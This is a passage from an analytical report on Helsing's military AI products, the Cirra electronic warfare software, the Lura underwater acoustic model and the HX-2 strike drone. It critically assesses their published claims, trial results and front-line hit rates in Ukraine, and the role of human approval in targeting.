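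On 14 November 2025, Saab (2025) announced two orders from Airbus worth about €549 million, with deliveries from 2025 to 2028. The first, for about €291 million, continues the work on Arexis. The second, for about €258 million, includes AI from both Saab and Helsing, and Saab booked it before the end of the year, after the authorities had approved it. On 19 November, Helsing reported a contract with Saab's German subsidiary for a "three-digit million" sum. If that money comes from the second order, as seems likely, Helsing's share is between €100 million and about €258 million. Bloomberg had put the planned purchase of Arexis and the Eurofighters' anti-radar missiles at around €1.2 billion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Germany to award Saab and Northrop Grumman €1.2 billion Eurofighter electronic warfare* (2025).

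The three-year integration period for Cirra runs to late 2028, which leaves little time before Saab's deliveries end. The programme will have taken about seven years from selection to service. Helsing promised in 2023 that the finished system would allow updates "at the speed of software", and nobody can test this in service before about 2030.

Airbus (2025) says it will fit Arexis to both existing and newly built German Eurofighters. Calibre Defence's *Arexis* estimates that up to 35 aircraft could carry it, up from the original 15. Calibre takes Helsing's part of the work to cover only those 15.

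The most useful independent view of the system comes from Calibre's analyst, Sam Cranny-Evans, who expects the AI to help Arexis understand threat signals faster and tailor its jamming and deception to them. He also considers the need urgent, because most of NATO's aircraft for suppressing air defences are American and Washington might move them to the Pacific. That is a good reason to buy such a system, but his view of the AI is a prediction that no public test has confirmed. Helsing flew Cirra on a testbed aircraft before signing the contract, but it ran those flights itself and published no results. Errors will matter more once the software influences the jamming, because a wrong identification could then lead to the wrong countermeasure as well as a wrong label on the pilot's display.

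In June 2026 Helsing announced its own electronic warfare aircraft, the CA-1EA. Chomsky, in *Helsing presents CA-1EA autonomous electronic warfare aircraft*, reports that it will jam ground radars to open a corridor for the aircraft behind it. It shares its airframe, engine and autonomy software with the attack version of the CA-1 Europa and differs mainly in its payload. Helsing plans initial service for the attack version in 2029 and for the CA-1EA in 2031. Neither had flown by September 2026, when n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) put the CA-1's first real test flight in 2027. Cirra would be an obvious part of the CA-1EA's payload, though Helsing has not announced that. It would need to be more reliable there than on the Eurofighter, because no pilot would be on board to question its output.

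### Lura and the SG-1 Fathom

Navies recognise ships by their sound, much as air forces recognise radars by their signals. A five-bladed propeller that turns twice a second produces a tone at 10 hertz, engines and pumps add other tones, and analysts compare the pattern with recordings of known vessels. The pattern shifts when the ship changes speed or a part wears out. A ship's crew cannot change the pattern through software, as a radar crew can, but submarine builders work hard to make it faint, and the sea is full of other noise.

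Helsing analyses underwater sound with Lura, which it calls a large acoustic model, by analogy with the large language models behind chatbots. Helsing trained Lura on decades of recordings. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing unveils Lura and SG-1 Fathom to revolutionise maritime surveillance*, it classifies and locates ships and submarines and can distinguish between vessels of the same class. The sound is collected by the SG-1 Fathom, a glider about two metres long that weighs 60 kilograms and can patrol for up to three months. Helsing envisages one operator controlling hundreds of these gliders, at a tenth of the cost of crewed anti-submarine patrols.

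*AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) quotes Helsing's two main claims from the launch in May 2025, that Lura detects signatures "10 times quieter than other AI models" and that it works up to 40 times faster than humans. Helsing compared Lura's sensitivity only with other AI models, which it did not name, so the claims don't show that Lura can detect fainter sounds than a trained sonar operator can.

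"Ten times quieter" is also ambiguous. If it refers to sound intensity, and the sound spreads evenly in all directions, Lura could detect the same submarine √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far away as the other models. If it refers to sound pressure, Lura could detect it 10 times as far away, because intensity depends on the square of pressure. Temperature layers and background noise would change both results in a real sea.

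Speed helps when hundreds of gliders record for months, but the false-alarm rate probably matters more. If 200 gliders each classified sound one minute at a time, they would make 288,000 classifications a day. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, the single operator would have to check 288 false alarms a day. Helsing has published no false-alarm rate, detection range or accuracy figure for Lura.

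Accounts differ on where Lura runs. Resilience Media's *Helsing unveils AI-powered acoustic detection system to ward off naval threats* (2025) reports that the gliders send their data to computers on shore in real time, while Naval News' *Helsing completes at-sea trials of integrated Fathom / Lura UUV capability* (2025) describes the software as onboard. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged glider can't stream sound by radio. It is more plausible that the glider analyses the sound on board and sends a short report once it surfaces, though that wait may make the report late.

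### Trials at sea

Helsing, the glider company Blue Ocean and the British defence company QinetiQ spent three months on simulations and tests in a Scottish loch, then operated several gliders together in July 2025 at BUTEC, the Defence Ministry's underwater test range off western Scotland. Amelia Gould, who runs Helsing's maritime business, told Naval News that the team pushed the glider to its design limits and learned, among other things, that production models need sturdier wings than the 3D-printed ones. Her colleague Katie Raine said in Navy Leaders' *Helsing Pushing Hard To Extend Scope Of Acoustic Surveillance System* (2025) that the gliders had not yet reached their intended depth of 1,000 metres. These engineering results are believable, partly because they include shortcomings. Helsing's only comment on detection was that the trials had gone well. QinetiQ operates the range and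 knows how to assess such systems, but it was also Helsing's partner in the product.

The Royal Navy then ran its own comparison. Allison (2025) reported that a British minister had told Parliament that Helsing would give the navy a demonstration in December 2025. It was meant to inform Atlantic Net, a service in which contractors would watch for submarines in the North Atlantic. Under the plan described in a government procurement notice (Find a Tender, 2025), algorithms would sort the acoustic data and naval staff would analyse what remained. The Royal Navy (2026) called four months of industry demonstrations successful and listed gliders among the technology it had assessed, but it published no results for individual companies.

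Outside specialists have commented more on the plan than on the software. Peter Roberts of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Adams (2025) that the navy lacks the ships for the job and is turning to drones because they are cheaper. The trials made public so far have not resolved any of Army Recognition's questions about the glider's detection range, its exposure to trawling and tampering, and the work of maintaining hundreds of small vehicles in the North Atlantic.

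Scott (2026), in *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner*, reported from industry sources that Helsing's consortium was one of five still in contention to become the Atlantic Net mission partner, out of 26 compliant proposals. In November 2026 the navy chose Ocean Infinity, which had been one of Helsing's partners when Lura was launched. Naval News' *UK Launches £90M 'Atlantic Net' Project to Protect Undersea Cables* (2026) says the framework will lead to £90 million of investment. According to Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD invests GBP 90 million in Atlantic Net initiative*, Ocean Infinity will work with "specialist partners", which it has not named.

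The decision is only weak evidence against Lura, because the navy was buying a complete service, including vessels, communications and remote operations, and a consortium could lose on any of these. But Helsing has lost its most likely chance to prove the software over months at sea with a navy checking the results.

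## What can the HX-2 drone do without its data link, and how has it performed?

Soldiers have used the HX-2 more widely than most of Helsing's products, and the company's boldest claim is that jamming cannot stop it. At a briefing covered by UAS Vision, Köhler described a normal mission. The last column of the table is an inference from his description.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a link in flight? |
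|---|---|---|
| Target report | The drone receives coordinates and a description, such as a battle tank in position | No, if this happens before launch |
| Flight | After the operator's launch command, the drone flies to the target area automatically | No, as long as it can navigate |
| Search | The drone looks for the reported target | No |
| Confirmation | The operator checks the target and approves the attack | Yes, in both directions |
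| Final approach | The drone steers itself to the target | No |

Midcourse navigation covers the second step, and terminal guidance covers the last. heise online's *Swarm formation* reports that the HX-2 uses stored maps for midcourse navigation, so it does not depend on satellite signals alone. Only confirmation clearly needs the data link, because the operator has to receive a picture and send approval back to the drone.

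Helsing describes the operator as "on the loop", but a drone that has to wait for approval has a person in the loop.

### Is it immune to jamming?

Jamming is a serious problem for drones in Ukraine. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* cites a briefing to the British Parliament that noted reports that Russian electronic warfare caused 75% of Ukrainian drone losses. When Helsing launched the HX-2 in December 2024, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". Company material quoted in Rozouvan's *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK* went further, calling the drone "immune to electronic warfare". Rozouvan took this to mean that the drone could still search for, identify and attack targets when cut off from its operator.

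Seven months later, Brünjes gave reporters a different account, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025). He said a person must approve each attack. If a drone loses contact, he said, it aborts the attack and flies back to the last point where it had a link, and a person then has to decide again.

The two accounts may concern different phases of the mission. A Ukrainian drone commander told DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that the HX-2 flies on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed the target. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which summarises a film by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, adds that it does so even if jamming cuts the link completely. If so, the drone would turn back only if it lost contact before confirmation. This is plausible, but Helsing has not publicly confirmed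 it. Brünjes spoke of aborting the attack, which could include one that the operator had already approved. The rule may also have changed since 2025 or differ between customers.

"Immune" is too strong even on the favourable reading, because a drone that loses its link before confirmation and does not regain it may survive but fails its mission. The same commander told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

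Brünjes also said that human approval forces Helsing to have the decision made farther from the target. At 220 kilometres per hour, its advertised top speed, the drone covers about 61 metres a second. An operator who confirmed a target when the drone was two kilometres away would be committing to an attack about 33 seconds later, long enough for a civilian car to arrive. Confirming later would leave less time for the scene to change but would require the data link to last longer.

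### Training the software pilot

Köhler says the last three seconds of the flight largely decide whether the drone hits its target. It can make up for earlier errors, but in the final dive it has to react within milliseconds to the wind, its own speed and any movement of the target. He estimates that a system needs 3,000 to 4,000 test flights before it flies accurately in a wide range of conditions. Flying all of these outdoors would take years, so Helsing relies on its simulator.

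Helsing has wrecked about 30 drones a week for two years, or roughly 3,100 in total (30 × 104 = 3,120). That is already within Köhler's range, so the simulator seems to be of little use unless each major change to the software or payload needs thousands of flights of its own. This is the most likely explanation, and it would mean that the simulator saves Helsing from wrecking another few thousand drones each time.

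Ukrainian soldiers had trouble with faulty catapults and with ground stations that wouldn't connect. Training the flight software in a simulator cannot fix these problems.

### The HF-1 and the first HX-2s in Ukraine

Ukrainians criticised the plywood HF-1 as too expensive and ineffective, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026). Bloomberg had also seen a presentation dated 20 November 2025 from a unit of the German defence ministry. According to the presentation, Ukraine had received about half of the 4,000 HF-1s it was due and still had some 40% of those in its inventory. That left about 800 strike drones unused during a war, which suggests weak demand.

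The HF-1 seems to have improved later. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit that DW visited, said its first results were poor, but that Helsing responded to feedback and the drone has since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. This is one soldier's estimate, but it supports Helsing's argument for frequent updates better than most of the company's own material does. Helsing told Kyiv Post that the contract had always provided for a switch from the HF-1 to the HX-2.

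The switch went badly at first. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, Brünjes expected in July 2025 that the HX-2 would qualify for Ukrainian use within weeks. According to the November presentation, only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. The published accounts do not give the number of drones tested, which could be as few as four. Helsing disputed the figure and said it did not know of the presentation. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

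The presentation also covered the drones' AI. Both the HF-1 and the HX-2 were supposed to have terminal guidance, midcourse guidance and visual target acquisition. At least some of the AI components for these features appear to have been missing, but accounts of Bloomberg's article differ on the details. Espreso writes that the drones "didn't have all features installed", and Kutielieva and Balachuk, in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, write that some components were missing. Kyiv Post writes that the drones "lacked all the AI components necessary for these features", which could mean that they had none or that the set was incomplete.

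Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators. Kutielieva and Balachuk attribute this to three people and Espreso to five. A drone without working terminal guidance would likely fail this way, so the tests reveal little about how well Helsing's AI copes with jamming. But they show that some drones reached front-line soldiers without functions that Helsing had been advertising for almost a year.

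### Five hits in 14

The best-known figure for the HX-2's hit rate comes from a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. Militarnyi, citing the German newspaper Welt, reports that the drone hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36%. The misses were mostly due to technical problems, including unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets, rather than Russian air defences. Defence24 puts more weight on jamming. It adds that operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost drones as a result, and that officials and the company said the data came from an earlier configuration. The Jerusalem Post, citing Politico, gives the same figure, which probably comes from the same document rather than a second test.

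Fourteen flights are too few to estimate the HX-2's success rate precisely. If the flights are independent and each has the same chance of success, the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which is standard for small samples, runs from about 16% to 61%. The HX-2 could therefore have been a poor weapon or a fairly good one. Bloomberg noted that early in the war most drones had effective hit rates as low as 10%.

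Multiplying the 25% launch rate by the 36% hit rate gives an overall hit rate of 9%, but this is valid only if the 36% covers just the drones that launched, ideally from the same batch. Welt also reported that many drones were not ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off. If the 14 cases behind the 36% figure include such failures, multiplying by 25% would count them twice.

DW visited the front near Pokrovsk in March 2026 and reported on three attempts to launch the HX-2. On the first, the motor did not start because of a problem connecting with the ground station. On the second, the drone took off, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the flight. On the third, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck and later showed DW the video. The success rate is 33% if all three launch attempts are counted, 50% if only the two flights are counted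 and 100% if only the completed attack is counted.

### Helsing's rebuttal and the trials behind it

Helsing (2026) responded to Bloomberg's article on the day it appeared. The company said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It also said that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use and that it was delivering several hundred a month. The request for over 1,000 drones is the strongest of these points, because the soldiers who made it had seen the failures themselves. However, Germany pays for the drones, so a unit loses little by asking for more.

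Helsing also cited hit rates of 100% or very close to it in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but gave no counts. In *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, Molinelli (2025) reports that British forces used the drone 15 times in simulated tactical scenarios, with soldiers of the Royal Regiment of Scotland carrying out every launch except the first. He does not say how many hit. Even if all 15 did, the result would be compatible with a true hit rate of about 80%.

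Flying conditions in Kenya were difficult. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain, and reports that Helsing's competitor Stark launched two drones there and missed with both. Ordinary soldiers did most of the launching in the exercise, which is good evidence that they can fly the HX-2 without Helsing's engineers.

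The German results are similar. DroneXL (2026) reports that in December 2025 Carsten Breuer, Germany's highest-ranking soldier, cited hit probabilities above 90% for both the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Virtus missed on all four attempts in German and British trials. Either Stark fixed its drone very quickly or the results depend heavily on how the test is set up, so a hit rate from one trial is a poor guide to the next.

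The clearest count of the HX-2's successes and misses comes from Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania in May 2026. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports 15 successful engagements and two near misses from 17 drones, citing the news site Axios. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes the count to the US military. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said soldiers told him the drone could find and track targets with onboard computer vision and "fly even under jamming". He also said that many Helsing engineers were there.

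By the same method as before, 15 hits in 17 are consistent with a true hit rate between about 66% and 97%. That whole range is above the range for the 14 Ukrainian cases, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The drone had probably improved, and hitting targets is easier in an exercise than in a war.

In autumn 2026 the HX-2 spent three weeks in European Defence Agency trials with the Portuguese armed forces. Helsing said the drone achieved a "100% strike rate", including against moving targets, while jamming blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). This supports the claim about navigation, although Helsing again did not say how many flights there were. It does not show what happens when jamming also cuts the operator's data link, the problem Bloomberg's sources had complained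 about.

Range trials are a good test of whether the drone can find and hit a target under known conditions. At the front, however, the enemy changes its jamming, crews fly when ordered, and the target may have moved or already be burning. Commenting on Stark's failures, an official at the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that it was refreshing to see real range tests rather than claims of success that are hard to verify.

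### At the front in 2026

By March, the crew that DW met was using at least some of the AI functions at issue in the November presentation. Its commander, who goes by the call sign Black, said the HX-2 could identify targets by itself but could not tell whether one had already been destroyed. He also praised its speed and agility, which make it harder to shoot down. The soldiers described other shortcomings that they did not want published. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was still adapting the drones to Russian electronic warfare.

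Later figures are higher. 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Helsing said in July 2026 that about 70% of the HX-2's combat missions succeeded. In the UNITED24 film, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put the success rate at about 80% of launched drones and blamed the failures on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss. Neither source explains how it counted aborted flights. A defence industry source told Rozouvan in October that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year. The source added that some users praised the drone, which doesn't use Starlink, for reaching targets near Donetsk city where Russian jamming of Starlink stops other drones.

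These reports make it likely that the drone has improved a good deal since 2025, but they come from the manufacturer, an industry source and a state broadcaster's film. Helsing or the Ukrainian forces could settle much of the argument by publishing counts from the thousands of missions flown.

A hit rate also has to be judged against the drone's price. 24 Канал puts that at about €17,500, so each hit costs about €49,000 at a 36% success rate and €25,000 at 70%. Both are cheap if the target is a rocket launcher, such as the one the 59th Brigade destroyed, but the difference matters more if it is a truck.

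### The German live-warhead trials

In the week of 9 November 2026, the German armed forces fired HX-2s with live warheads, carrying out key parts of the testing at their test centre in Meppen. The drones had to hit set targets reliably and the warheads had to work properly on impact, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). Both the HX-2 and Virtus, another attack drone, passed. The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026).

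The trials covered the mission from the approach to the effect of the warhead. The wider qualification, which examines how all the components work together, is still under way, and according to Großwald, parliament has made it a condition for series orders. The first deliveries, for training, should arrive before the end of 2026, and the army plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania from 2027. The contracts also set criteria under which Germany can end the purchase if the drones fall short.

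### What the operator's confirmation is worth

Höller reports that some arms control researchers have raised concerns about autonomous targeting in such weapons. Helsing responds by pointing to the human confirmation step. Brünjes told reporters he had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and that he wanted a person to decide in such places.

How much control this gives the operator depends on what they can see. The Ukrainian document described unstable video and a camera that made targets hard to identify from a distance. Those faults lower the hit rate and make the approval less meaningful, since an operator with a poor picture can do little more than trust the software's label. The software makes mistakes that a person may catch, such as choosing a vehicle that is already wrecked. The operator is also under pressure to decide quickly, because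 the drone would turn back if the link failed.

Brünjes said that Helsing could technically remove the human approval step but had decided against it on moral grounds. He added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", because an opponent without such scruples might win. The requirement for human approval is therefore a policy of Helsing and its customers, and a software update could change it.
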